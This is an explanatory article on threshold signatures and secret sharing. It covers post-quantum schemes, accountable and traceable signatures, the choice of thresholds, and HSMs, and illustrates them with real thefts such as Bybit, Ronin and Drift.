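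Larger groups have several options, each with drawbacks. Quorus, another scheme submitted to NIST, sets no limit on the number of keyholders, but most of them must be honest. Kao and Chang (2026), in *TALUS*, count 16 to 29 rounds of messages for each Quorus signature. Their own scheme needs one or two rounds once the keyholders have prepared nonces. Other designs give up compatibility with ML-DSA. Arzaki, Esgin and colleagues (2026), in *LaTSEC*, describe one for 60 keyholders and compare it with earlier ones, such as Olingo.

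| Scheme | Keyholders | Signature size | Works with ML-DSA software | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celi and colleagues | Up to 6 | 2.4 kB | Yes | Up to about 1 MB of messages per keyholder |
| Quorus | No fixed limit | 2.4 kB | Yes | 16 to 29 rounds |
| TALUS, revised | No fixed limit | 2.4 kB | Yes | A new key after about 16,000 signatures |
| Olingo | 1,024 | 11.3 kB | No | 852 kB of messages per keyholder |
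| LaTSEC | 60 | 43.6 kB | No | Safe against only 6 conspirators, but 46 must sign |

The ML-DSA sizes are for the lowest security level. LaTSEC departs far from a plain threshold rule, as its entry in the last column shows. Six conspirators cannot forge a signature, and a random group of 46 can sign at least 99 per cent of the time, but the scheme does not guarantee that a group of, say, 20 is unable to forge. It also relies on a trusted dealer.

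TALUS shows how young the field is. In July 2026, Niot's *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* broke its fully distributed version, which Kao and Chang had described as secure against any t − 1 corrupt keyholders. Niot co-authored the rival scheme from Celi and colleagues, but the attack is simple enough to check. In TALUS's version of Feldman's check, instead of powers of g, the keyholders published their secrets multiplied by a public matrix. Anyone can undo that multiplication with the school method for solving simultaneous equations, so an eavesdropper on the creation of the key could recover every share.

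Niot also found that each signature leaked a little about the key, so a few hundred million signatures would reveal all of it. Kao and Chang have since revised the scheme and now limit each key to about 16,000 signatures, after which the group must create a new one. They argue that any scheme that reveals a sum of the keyholders' nonces in the exact ML-DSA format needs some limit. A key that signs once a day would last 45 years, so the limit would barely matter for a key at the top of a system such as DNSSEC, but a server that signs ten times a second would reach it in half an hour. The scheme's security still depends on a recent analysis that few people outside the team have had time to attack.

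### What the keyholders see

If a threshold scheme is sound, a valid signature proves that someone used at least t shares on exactly that message. It doesn't prove that t people understood the message or were even present, since malware on t keyholders' devices could use their shares without them.

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about 1.5 billion dollars this way in February 2025. Moving the funds required approval from several people. The thieves had tampered with the web interface that the approvers used, so their screens showed a routine transfer while their devices received a transaction that handed over control of the wallet. Enough people approved it, and every signature was valid. Bybit's wallet counted separate signatures instead of combining shares into one, but a threshold signature would also have been valid, because the keyholders meant to sign and the cryptography worked.

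The FROST specification recommends that keyholders check each message so that they do not act as "signing oracles", which sign whatever they receive. It leaves the check to each application. For a payment, keyholders can confirm that the transaction is well formed and that the people responsible intended it. Checking becomes much harder if the device shows only a hash, because keyholders cannot tell from a hash whether a payment is a salary or a theft. FROST signs the full message by default, so the content is at least available to keyholders.

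A higher threshold would have done little to protect Bybit if the additional approvers had used the same interface. Keyholders protect one another only if they use different means to check what they are signing, for example by decoding the message on separate equipment and comparing it with an instruction that arrived by another route. These checks take time, which is a bigger problem for an exchange that moves money every day than for an organisation that signs once a quarter.

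## Schemes that reveal which keyholders acted

A FROST signature doesn't show which quorum made it. In the toy example, keyholders 1, 3 and 5 produced the signature 30 and 8, but keyholders 1, 2 and 4 would have produced the same two numbers if their nonces had also added up to 13. In a group of seven with a threshold of three, any of the 35 possible quorums could have made a given signature, and no amount of computing can narrow them down.

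In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, Boneh and Komlo (2022) distinguish private signatures, which hide who signed, from accountable signatures, which identify every signer. A company that splits its web server's key among several machines would probably want private signatures, so that attackers can't learn how many machines they have to break into or which ones are online. A bank that requires three of five executives to approve a transfer would want the signature on a fraudulent transfer to identify the three who approved it.

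### Separate keys and joint signatures

In the simplest accountable scheme, each keyholder has their own key pair rather than a share of one key. The group's public key is the list of all their public keys, and a message needs t valid signatures. Many Bitcoin wallets work this way, as did Bybit's. The total signature size and the number of checks grow with the quorum, so three Ed25519 signatures take up 192 bytes and need three checks.

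Multisignatures compress the separate signatures into one. The keyholders add up their partial answers as in FROST, but without Shamir's weights, because there is no common key to reconstruct. Suppose keyholders 1, 3 and 5 have separate private keys 3, 5 and 6 and public keys 100, 14 and 9, and use the same nonces and challenge as before. Their partial answers are 12, 16 and 9, which add up to 3 modulo 17. The signature consists of R = 30, z = 3 and a list of the signers. Anyone can check it by multiplying the three public keys to get 34 and confirming that 8³ and 30 × 34⁹ are both 100 modulo 103. If the signers list keyholder 2, whose public key is 64, instead of keyholder 3, the second number becomes 93 and the check fails.

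Boneh and Komlo require that no group of dishonest signers, however large, be able to produce a valid signature that implicates someone who did not sign the message. But an accountable signature identifies keys, not people. At Bybit, it would have identified the keys of the approvers, whom the thieves had deceived.

*Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, presents the first accountable schemes that let keyholders refresh their shares without changing the public key.

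### Signatures that only a tracer can open

Boneh and Komlo's design, TAPS (threshold, accountable and private signatures), hides the signers from the public but lets a tracer with a tracing key identify them. A combiner assembles each signature. The practical version uses Schnorr signatures.

1. At the start, each signer gets their own key pair, and the combiner and the tracer get a key each. The group's public key contains the signers' public keys and, in encrypted form, the threshold.
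2. A quorum signs as in the multisignature above, and the combiner adds up the results to get R and z.
3. The combiner publishes R, which is random and gives no clue to the signers. The combiner encrypts z for the tracer and leaves out the list of names.
4. The combiner adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Here the statement is that the encrypted z completes a valid signature by exactly as many keyholders as the encrypted threshold requires.
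5. The combiner signs the whole package. Otherwise an attacker could submit doctored packages for tracing and use the results to learn about genuine ones.
6. Anyone can check the proof and the combiner's signature.
7. To trace a signature, the tracer decrypts the hidden part and looks for the set of signers whose public keys fit it. With three of seven there are only 35 sets to try. For larger groups, the proof includes an encrypted list of signers that the tracer can read directly.

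| Role | What they learn | What a thief could do with their key |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The threshold, and in some versions who else is signing | Contribute one signature towards the threshold |
| Combiner | The threshold and the signers of every signature | Learn the threshold, but not forge a signature or frame anyone |
| Tracer | The signers of any signature they trace | Identify the signers of every signature, but not forge one or frame anyone |
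| Public | That enough keyholders signed | (no secret key) |

If the combiner only kept a log of who signed, a dishonest quorum could persuade it not to record a signature, or delete the entry afterwards. In TAPS, every valid signature contains encrypted evidence of who signed, so the tracing key can stay in a safe deposit box until something goes wrong. Publishing the tracing key would turn TAPS into an accountable scheme, and destroying it would turn TAPS into a private one.

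Combining privacy with accountability makes signatures larger. With seven keyholders, a signature in the simpler version contains 30 numbers, or about 960 bytes if each takes 32 bytes, which is 15 times the size of an Ed25519 signature. A second version makes signatures about 40 times shorter for large groups, but the tracer must do roughly a million calculations for every 40 keyholders. Software that checks ordinary Schnorr signatures can't check either version. The group also can't sign if the combiner's key is lost.

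### Who should hold the tracing key

Someone who holds the tracing key alone can identify every signer without telling anyone. Boneh and Komlo suggest that a trusted party hold the key or that a group share it. The signers would be a poor choice for that group. If tracing required five of the seven people who can sign, the three who signed a fraudulent transfer could block the trace by refusing. Auditors, a court or a supervisory board have less reason to protect the culprits, and they could split the key so that none of them can trace alone.

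*Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides the tracer's power further. For each signature, the signers choose a group of notaries whose identities stay secret. The tracer can identify the signers only after the required number of notaries have each done part of the decryption. That number can vary with the matter. Freezing a company's assets, for example, might require both the police and the finance department to agree. The scheme also spreads the combining and tracing over many computers, which do the work in protected areas of the processor that the operators can't see into.

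This removes the single tracer, but a quorum planning a fraud could choose the notaries least likely to cooperate. The public can verify that there are enough authorised notaries, but not that they are independent of the signers. A panel appointed in advance by someone other than the signers would be safer. The signers' privacy also depends on the processor's manufacturer.

### Tracing leaked shares

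Keyholders can also do harm without signing anything, by selling their shares. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a scenario in which a collector offers 100 dollars for each share of a secret that a customer has stored across several servers. The sellers first run their shares through a function that removes anything that could identify the seller. A server operator who cares only about money has little reason to refuse, because his share is useless to the collector if too few others sell, and he misses out on the money if many do.

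The customer needs evidence that will convince a court. In Shamir's scheme the dealer knows every share, so a customer who acted as dealer could have fabricated any evidence. Goyal and colleagues therefore have the dealer and each keyholder jointly generate that keyholder's share, so the dealer doesn't know part of it. Finding that part in the collector's material implicates the keyholder, because the dealer can't fabricate it, even with the help of all the other keyholders. However, the length of a share grows with the square of the secret's length, so a 128-bit key needs shares of about 16,000 bits. The tracer also needs the material the collector bought and a description of the functions that disguised it.

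The scheme in *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) requires less information, and its shares are only twice the size of Shamir's. In its model, a coalition of fewer than t keyholders builds its shares into a device, such as a scrambled program, that outputs the secret when a buyer supplies the missing shares. The tracer can't look inside the device but can feed it made-up shares and study the outputs.

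Boneh and colleagues first change how the dealer numbers the shares. If keyholders had the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, the device could give no output whenever a test share had a conspirator's number, and tracing in a large group could take an impractical number of attempts. The dealer therefore draws each keyholder's number at random from a very large range. The device then can't determine whose number a test share has, and each number identifies its keyholder.

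Suppose the dealer in the toy example drew the numbers 1 and 3 for two conspirators. They have built their shares, 15 and 10, into a device that needs one more share. The tracer picks another number x and submits a made-up share at x with the value 0, then one at x with the value 1. The difference between the two outputs is the weight the device gives the made-up share, and this weight depends on the hidden numbers 1 and 3.

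| Number x on the made-up share | Output for value 0 | Output for value 1 | Difference (modulo 17) | Inverse of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 14 | 11 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 | 11 | 14 |

The inverse of the weight is (1 − x)(3 − x)/3, which is zero only when x is one of the hidden numbers. The tracer doesn't know this formula but knows it is quadratic, so three points are enough to determine it. The only quadratic that fits the last column is 1 + 10x + 6x², which is zero modulo 17 at the conspirators' numbers, x = 1 and x = 3.

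A device may give wrong answers, either by accident or because it was built to confuse the tracer. The tracer then submits more shares and uses an error-correction method to find the polynomial that fits enough of the answers. With two conspirators and a device that works half the time, Boneh and colleagues' suggested settings require about 131,000 queries at the common 128-bit security level.

To prevent framing, the tracer receives only the output of a one-way function applied to each keyholder's number, and the number itself serves as evidence. A tracer who extracts a number from a device can show that it matches a keyholder's published value, but framing an innocent keyholder would require reversing the function. A dealer who kept the numbers could still frame a keyholder. Preventing that would require generating the shares jointly, which is more complicated.

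Boneh and colleagues also adapted Blakley's geometric scheme, in which each keyholder has a plane. The device has to output a whole point, and the tracer looks for the keyholders whose planes contain it. The tracer needs only one successful query, which may help if the sellers run an online service that watches for suspicious customers. But this version's tracing key lets its holder check guesses at the secret, while the Shamir version's key reveals nothing about it.

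More recent work has weakened confidence in these guarantees. The 2024 schemes cover only devices that output the whole secret, so a device that outputs a hash of the secret could escape tracing. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, found that devices that defeat the guarantees of all earlier schemes are easy to build. They proposed stronger definitions and new schemes that meet them, including one that relies only on one-way functions. In their model, as Farràs and Guiot (2026) describe it in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, a device comes with a list of keyholders and has to work only with those people's shares. Farràs and Guiot designed a scheme for part of this model that is secure even against unlimited computing power. They also proved that tracing cannot be guaranteed in a more general model, where devices store earlier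 queries. An online service can easily do this, so traceable sharing may deter careless sellers more than careful ones.

### When t keyholders conspire

Traceable secret sharing does not work against a coalition of t or more keyholders, who are the people best able to misuse the secret. In the example, any three keyholders can compute the secret, 7, and sell it directly, and the number does not reveal who computed it. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (Qiao, Long and colleagues, 2026), which extends the idea to quantum information, excludes such coalitions for the same reason.

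Accountable signatures do not have this weakness, because the signers have no common secret to sell. If three executives sell their separate keys, the signatures the buyer makes with them will identify those three executives. TAPS gives the same protection as long as someone can use the tracing key.

Threshold traitor tracing does something similar for decryption. In an ordinary threshold scheme, t keyholders can sell a decryption key that identifies none of them, which Boneh, Partap and Rotem call a risk-free profit in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*. They use fingerprinting codes, sets of code words chosen so that a new word pieced together from several of them can be traced to at least one. If t or more keyholders build a decryption program from their key shares, a tracer can test the program and identify some of them. *Catching Many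 Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Zhandry, 2026) studies how to identify more of them. In the original schemes, only an authority with a secret key can trace. *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2025) proposes opening tracing to the public.

Traitor tracing can identify people who sell the means to decrypt, but not people who decrypt a file themselves and pass on the contents. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan mention the same gap in broadcasting, where a subscriber can decrypt a programme and stream it anonymously. Tracing is therefore more useful for a key that will open many future messages than for a key to a single valuable file, because a buyer who wants to read future messages wants a working decryption program.

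### Identifying a saboteur

A participant can also sabotage a signature by sending a wrong partial answer. A protocol has identifiable abort if the others can then tell who caused the failure. FROST has it because each keyholder has a public value, g raised to their share, that anyone can use to check their answer. In the earlier signing example, keyholder 3 had the public value 93, announced 14 and answered 3. The coordinator can confirm that 8³ and 14 × 93²⁷ are both 100 modulo 103, where 27 is the challenge times the keyholder's weight. If keyholder 3 had answered 4, the check would have failed because 8⁴ is 79 modulo 103.

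Identifying the keyholders who sabotage sessions prevents many failed attempts. Suppose the threshold is three of seven and two keyholders sabotage every session they join. Only 10 of the 35 possible quorums contain neither of them, so a coordinator who picks quorums at random will fail about 70 per cent of the time. If each failure identifies a culprit, whom the coordinator then excludes, at most two attempts can fail.

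This kind of check is difficult for many quantum-resistant schemes. In those that use Shamir's shares, keyholders have to mask their partial answers, so nobody can check the answers directly. Arzaki and colleagues describe two workarounds. The first adds a round of messages after a failure, and the second, which Olingo uses, attaches proofs to every signing message. Arzaki and colleagues' own scheme, LaTSEC, keeps the shares small enough for direct checks, which take 1.3 milliseconds each.

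A wrong answer is much better evidence of sabotage than a missing one. A keyholder who sends nothing may be a saboteur, have lost their connection or object to the message. Groups that expect disagreement should give keyholders a way to refuse openly, so that the others don't mistake an objection for a fault.

### Accountability and pressure on keyholders

Identifying signers discourages misuse and makes the damage easier to repair. Boneh and Komlo point out that if a thief uses a web server's stolen key, tracing the signatures would show which machines the thief broke into. Identification also protects innocent keyholders. If three of seven keyholders sign fraudulently, a private scheme leaves all seven under suspicion, while an accountable one clears the other four.

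But the same information helps anyone who wants to bribe keyholders to sign or punish them for signing. Bribing a keyholder is risky if the briber can't tell whether the keyholder signed, and a public list of signers removes this doubt. The list exposes approvals more than refusals, because the four keyholders who are not on it may have refused or may never have been asked. Keyholders who approve something that a powerful person wanted to stop are therefore likely to face the most pressure.

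Private signatures reduce this pressure but do not remove it. If three of seven keyholders must sign and every group of three is equally likely, an outsider can infer a 43 per cent chance that a particular keyholder signed. The chance rises to 71 per cent if five must sign, and to 100 per cent if all seven must. Privacy also does little to stop a keyholder who wants to be bribed, since they can let the briber watch them sign.

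TAPS hides the signers' names from the public only while its encryption is unbroken. The Schnorr version is vulnerable to quantum computers, so someone who saves the signatures today may be able to identify the signers later. FROST signatures do not have this risk.

The best choice depends on whom the keyholders have to fear. If they sign routine data in front of witnesses, the witnesses and access logs already show who was there, so a private signature hides little. A bank needs to know which executives approved a payment but the public doesn't, so TAPS or a private scheme with reliable internal records suits it. If a government or an employer might punish keyholders for a decision, people it can't pressure should hold the tracing key. If there are no such people, a private scheme is safer for the keyholders, but the group may never find out who signed something fraudulent.

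## Choosing how many keyholders there are and how many must agree

Raising the threshold makes a shared key harder to steal and easier to lose. The size of each effect depends on how likely individual keyholders are to be compromised or unavailable. Suppose that over some period an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of compromising each of seven keyholders, whether by theft, bribery or deception, and that each keyholder has a 20 per cent chance of being unavailable when the group needs to act. Suppose also that these events are all independent.

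The chance that the attacker compromises exactly k of the seven keyholders is the number of ways to pick k people from seven, multiplied by 0.05^k × 0.95^(7−k). At 3 of 7, the attacker needs at least three keyholders, and the chances for k = 3 to 7 add up to 0.38 per cent. At 5 of 7, the chances for k = 5 to 7 add up to 0.0006 per cent. The same calculation with 0.2 in place of 0.05 gives the chance that too many keyholders are unavailable for the group to act, which means five or more at 3 of 7 and three or more at 5 of 7.

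| Threshold | Attacker reaches a quorum | Group cannot act | Smallest blocking set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 30% | 0.001% | 7 |
| 2 of 7 | 4.4% | 0.04% | 6 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.47% | 5 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 3.3% | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 14.8% | 3 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.00001% | 42% | 2 |
| 7 of 7 | under 0.0000001% | 79% | 1 |

Moving from 3 of 7 to 5 of 7 cuts the risk of theft about 600-fold but makes the group about 30 times as likely to be unable to act. If the group needs to act once in the period, the higher threshold is better only if a theft would do more than about 38 times as much harm as a failure to act. A ratio that high is plausible for a group that can meet again next week, but much less so for one with a deadline.

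How much it matters if keyholders cannot act also depends on what else protects the system. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, calculates this for rollups, networks that process transactions outside the main Ethereum blockchain and use a proof system to show that the results are correct. A council of keyholders can overrule the proof system in case its software is faulty. Buterin gives each member a 10 per cent chance of failing, and assumes that a failed member both signs wrong things and refuses to sign right ones. A 4 of 7 council with full control then fails 0.27 per cent of the time. A 6 of 8 council has too few working members to act 3.8 per cent of the time, but this matters only if the proof system has also failed. On these figures, the 6 of 8 council is safer whenever the proof system has less than about a 7 per cent chance of failing.

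Adding keyholders can reduce both risks at once. With the original 5 and 20 per cent, a 9 of 15 group is stuck only 1.8 per cent of the time, and an attacker's chance of reaching a quorum is below one in a hundred million. *How to Back Up High-Value Secret Keys* (Garg, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup system for much larger groups, tested at 67 of 100. Such a group would be stuck about 0.07 per cent of the time. The system also keeps checking that custodians still have their shares, because people may not notice that they have lost something they use once a year. But it is hard to find a hundred custodians, especially ones whose failures are unrelated.

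### Blocking sets

A blocking set is a group of keyholders large enough to stop an action by refusing. If t of n keyholders must agree, blocking takes n − t + 1 people. Five must refuse at 3 of 7, but three are enough at 5 of 7. Raising the threshold therefore makes it harder for a few keyholders to act alone but easier for a few to obstruct. At 4 of 7, acting and obstructing both take four people.

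Low thresholds also allow contradictory orders. At 3 of 7, keyholders 1, 2 and 3 can sign an order while keyholders 4, 5 and 6 sign the opposite one, and both signatures are valid. Two quorums are certain to share a member only if the threshold is more than half the keyholders. At 5 of 7, any two quorums share at least three members.

In the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), counting the votes required all three trustees, so any one of them could block the count. IACR (2025) attributed the loss of one trustee's key to "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Anyone could see on the election's web page that two trustees had uploaded their part of the decryption and the third had not. The association started a second vote on 21 November with the same candidates, and promised written instructions for trustees and a threshold of 2 of 3.

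If each trustee has a 5 per cent chance of losing a key, requiring two of the three trustees instead of all three lowers the chance of a failed count from 14 per cent to 0.7 per cent. If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of compromising each trustee, the same change raises the chance that the attacker can read the votes from about 0.01 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The cryptologists who originally required all three presumably understood this trade-off well. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, point to the simplicity of the older method, in which each trustee creates a separate key and decryption needs all of them. Creating the keys takes about a dozen lines of code, which an expert can review on the spot. A general threshold scheme needs several rounds of secret messages and much more code.

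Benaloh and colleagues also describe a simple way to set up a 2-of-3 threshold. The three trustees sit around a table, and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then has two of the three keys, so any two trustees together have all three.

A blocking set can do more than obstruct if it is dishonest while the group creates its key. In the basic form of Pedersen's method, each participant publishes a number, and the product of these numbers is the public key. Benaloh and colleagues show how a participant who publishes last can cheat. Suppose the others have published 100 and 14, in the arithmetic modulo 103 used earlier. The last participant wants the public key to be 72, because they know its secret key, 7, so they publish 13, since 100 × 14 × 13 leaves a remainder of 72.

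The cheat then has to hand out shares of the secret number behind 13, which they would not know if the numbers were realistically large. They can still make up shares that pass everyone's checks if there are fewer than t honest participants, meaning that the dishonest ones form a blocking set. At 5 of 7, three conspirators could secretly hold the whole key from the start. Well-designed protocols prevent this by making participants prove that they know their secrets, but a group that raises its threshold above half should check that its software does this.

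### Failures with a common cause

The percentages so far assume that keyholders fail independently. But three of the seven might work for the same employer, answer to the same government or install the same malicious update, so one event could compromise all three. If such an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the risk at 3 of 7 rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0038, or about 1.4 per cent, most of it from the shared event. Training every keyholder until their individual risk fell from 5 to 1 per cent would lower the total only to 1.0 per cent.

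A higher threshold helps, but less than the first table suggests. At 5 of 7, an attacker who already has three keyholders needs two of the remaining four, and the total risk is 0.015 per cent, 24 times the figure for independent failures. If the shared event destroyed three shares instead of exposing them, a 5 of 7 group would be permanently unable to act.

The Ronin bridge, which held cryptocurrency for players of the online game Axie Infinity, needed signatures from five of its nine validator computers to approve a withdrawal. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the validators. A fifth validator belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

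Ronin's *Back to Building* recounts that in March 2022 attackers deceived one Sky Mavis employee and from there gained control of the company's four validators. The old permission gave them the fifth signature. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-linked currency, a total that Fortune (2022) valued at around 622 million dollars.

If each of nine independent keyholders has a 5 per cent risk of being compromised, an attacker has a 0.003 per cent chance of compromising at least five. At Ronin, compromising one company was enough, so the comparable figure was 5 per cent. Revoking the permission would have lowered it only to about 1.1 per cent, because the attackers would then have needed that company and any one of the five outside validators.

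Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the network and it didn't want approvals to get stuck. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. The company's four validators and one outsider could no longer move the money on their own, but any two validators could now block every withdrawal. Ronin also planned to expand to 21 validators within three months and eventually to more than 100.

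The Fantom Foundation, a customer of the Multichain bridge, said that Multichain's terms promised a network of computers "incapable of one-person control". On 7 July 2023, more than 127 million US dollars left the bridge. Fantom argued that this was possible because Multichain's chief executive had ultimate control of the assets. The Singapore High Court described the case when it assessed Fantom's damages in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (Mohamed Faizal, 2024). Multichain did not take part, so the judge relied mainly on Fantom's account and made no finding on its merits.

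Multichain's staff gave a similar explanation in a statement that Binance reposted. They said Chinese police had taken the chief executive from his home on 21 May, and the people who operated the computers then lost access to them. All the computers ran under his personal cloud account, which no one else on the team could open. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*, the team attributed the July outflow to an unknown party and said that his sister moved about 107 million dollars more a few days later to protect it. The team had thus lost control of the bridge, while someone else was apparently able to steal from it.

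Counting keyholders would not have exposed the problem at Multichain, because they all depended on the same cloud account. A shared supplier is also easy to overlook. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that the tampering that misled Bybit's approvers began on one developer's computer at the company behind their wallet software. Benaloh and colleagues find the same weakness in elections, where trustees typically run identical software and press the buttons they are told to press. Whoever supplies that software could read the votes without corrupting any trustee.

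### Spreading control across organisations and countries

An organisation needs t shares to use the key alone and n − t + 1 to block its use, so the group must give it fewer than either number. One organisation can therefore hold up to three shares in a 4 of 7 scheme, but only two in a 3 of 7 or 5 of 7 scheme. The same limits apply to countries, cloud providers and anything else whose failure could affect several keyholders at once. To keep any one government from seizing or blocking its key, a 5 of 7 group needs keyholders in at least four countries.

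Many groups guard against only one of these dangers. Under the Ethereum rule that Buterin describes, at least three members of a 6 of 8 council must come from outside the main organisation. The organisation then has at most five members, which is fewer than the six needed to act but more than the three needed to block a decision. Buterin considers the rule far from perfect even against joint action, since outsiders can collude with insiders or be compromised by the same hack.

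Distance makes people harder to assemble. If spreading the keyholders around the world raised each one's chance of being unavailable from 20 to 30 per cent, a 3 of 7 group would be unable to act 2.9 per cent of the time instead of 0.47 per cent. A 5 of 7 group would be unable to act 35 per cent of the time. Keyholders who can sign remotely don't have to travel, but they need secure equipment at home, which often comes from the same supplier.

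Weighted thresholds give some keyholders more shares than others. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, with a threshold of three. The president could sign alone, and a vice-president would need one colleague. This fits the hierarchy of many organisations, but it makes the keyholders with the most shares the obvious first targets for a thief. Ronin's scheme was weighted in practice, because one company had four or five of the nine votes.

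Grouped thresholds split the secret twice. The dealer might divide it among three regions so that any two regions can recover it, then divide each region's share among three residents so that any two of them can recover that share. The table compares this with two plain thresholds for nine people. The figures in the middle column allow for a 1 per cent chance of an event that compromises everyone in one region.

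| Rule for nine people | Attacker succeeds, independent risks | Attacker succeeds, with regional event | Group cannot act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 4 | 0.064% | 0.33% | 0.31% |
| Any 5 | 0.003% | 0.036% | 2.0% |
| 2 of 3 regions, each 2 of 3 people | 0.016% | 0.030% | 3.0% |

Grouping is barely better than a plain threshold of five here, and only if the regional event is a real danger. It is more useful when the groups differ in size. If a company supplies five of nine keyholders and two public bodies supply two each, the company can meet a plain threshold of four or five by itself. Requiring two of the three groups to agree prevents this, however many keyholders the company appoints. But a whole group can become unable to take part when a couple of its members are unavailable, even if everyone in the other groups is available.

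Buterin applies the idea to software in *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*. Three systems built on different principles check transactions. Each has one vote, and two must agree. He argues that the same attacker is much less likely to find bugs in both systems if they are of different kinds than if they are of the same kind.

### Separate thresholds for stopping

Some groups require many people to start an action but let a few stop it. Buterin suggests this in reply to the objection that six of eight council members may take too long to sign an emergency fix. Any one member could delay withdrawals by a week or two, giving the others time to assemble.

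Secret sharing cannot provide such a delay, because a threshold signature is valid as soon as t keyholders have made it. The delay has to come from whatever acts on the signature, such as a bank or a program on a blockchain. Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, had no waiting period when it lost 295 million dollars on 1 April 2026. Any two of its five council members could immediately change who controlled the exchange, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026). The threshold had been three only days earlier, according to Rekt's *Drift Protocol*. The attacker tricked two members into signing harmful instructions, then later used the signatures to take control and empty the exchange in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

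Drift (2026) is now adding delays and monitoring, and it needs both because a delay helps only if someone is watching. Sky Mavis discovered the Ronin theft after six days, and only because a user complained about a failed withdrawal, so a one-day delay would probably have made no difference.

How many keyholders it should take to stop an action depends on how much harm a needless stop would do. If any one of seven keyholders can stop payments, an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of controlling at least one of them, according to the first table. Requiring two keyholders to agree lowers that chance to 4.4 per cent, and the chance that too few are available is still only 0.04 per cent. A late payment usually does less harm than a stolen one, so an easy stop suits a bank. An easy stop would be dangerous for the DNS root, which needs fresh signatures on time. Anyone designing a veto over AI training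 would also have to weigh the harm of a needless stop against the harm of failing to stop.

Restarting a stopped system needs its own rule. Suppose two of seven keyholders can stop the system and five must agree to restart it. Any three can then stop it and keep it stopped indefinitely. *Stage 1 requirements update*, by L2BEAT, an organisation that rates the security of rollups, describes this problem at Scroll, where a small group could pause the network indefinitely and only a large majority of the council could restart it. Scroll responded by letting a minority of the council restart the network. Similarly, the group of seven could let any three restart the system, so that five would have to refuse to keep it stopped, but three dishonest keyholders could then cancel a justified pause.

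Pauses can also expire automatically. At Optimism, another rollup, a pause lasts three months. L2BEAT's *Stages edge cases* calculates that someone could block withdrawals for six months by using a local pause and a network-wide one back to back. After that, nobody can pause again until the council resets the mechanism, which prevents a keyholder from renewing a temporary pause forever.

A low threshold for restarting a system is useful only if the keyholders can do the work. At the rollup Starknet, any three of twelve council members can take over if the regular operator stops processing transactions, so ten would have to refuse before the network froze. But they would have to run demanding software at short notice, and L2BEAT doubts they could do it in time.

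## Hardware security modules

A hardware security module (HSM) holds the whole DNS root key and unlocks once three of seven people have each presented a credential. None of the seven holds a share of the key. The three-of-seven threshold is a rule in the device's firmware, the software that the manufacturer builds in.

### How an HSM works

At the DNS root, a key in an HSM goes through the following steps. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the thresholds.

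1. Staff initialise the device and create credentials for it. For the older model, the Keyper, these are smartcards. For its successor, the Thales Luna, they are small USB devices called iKeys.
2. The HSM draws random numbers and creates the key pair internally. It outputs the public key and keeps the signing key.
3. When the operators need a signature, three of seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from outside the organisations that run the root, make their credentials available. The HSM unlocks after the third.
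4. A laptop connected to the HSM sends it the data, and the HSM returns a signature. The officers have to stay until the HSM is locked again.
5. If someone opens the case, the HSM erases its keys. Staff can also trigger this erasure, called zeroisation, before they destroy an old device.

The policy is public and sets every smartcard's PIN to 11223344, so a credential is only as safe as the box that contains it.

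An HSM can restrict the types of operation it performs, for instance by allowing signatures without ever releasing the key, but it cannot determine whether the data should be signed. IANA's policy limits the root key to signing the root's own set of keys, but people have to enforce that limit by checking what the laptop sends to the HSM, just as Bybit's approvers needed to check what their devices received.

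### What the FIPS 140 levels test

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic devices, and NIST divides it into four increasing levels of security. The testing laboratory atsec lists the current version's physical requirements in its *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019).

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque covering that shows signs of tampering |
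| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, a response when someone opens a cover or door, protection against probes, and either protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages or tests of their effects |
| 4 | An envelope that detects tampering and responds to it, protection against abnormal conditions, and defences against deliberately induced faults |

Laboratories also examine how the device generates random numbers, tests itself and identifies its users. A Level 3 device must identify each operator individually, and a Level 4 device must require more than one proof of identity, such as a card and a PIN. The tests do not cover where the buyer keeps the credentials or what the buyer signs.

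The Keypers met Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, while the Lunas meet Level 3 of its successor, FIPS 140-3. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) defends the lower level. It identifies the main physical difference as Level 4's active monitoring, which erases the key on an intrusion even when the device is switched off. This protects against theft but increases the risk of losing the key, because the monitoring needs constant power from a battery, which can become a single point of failure.

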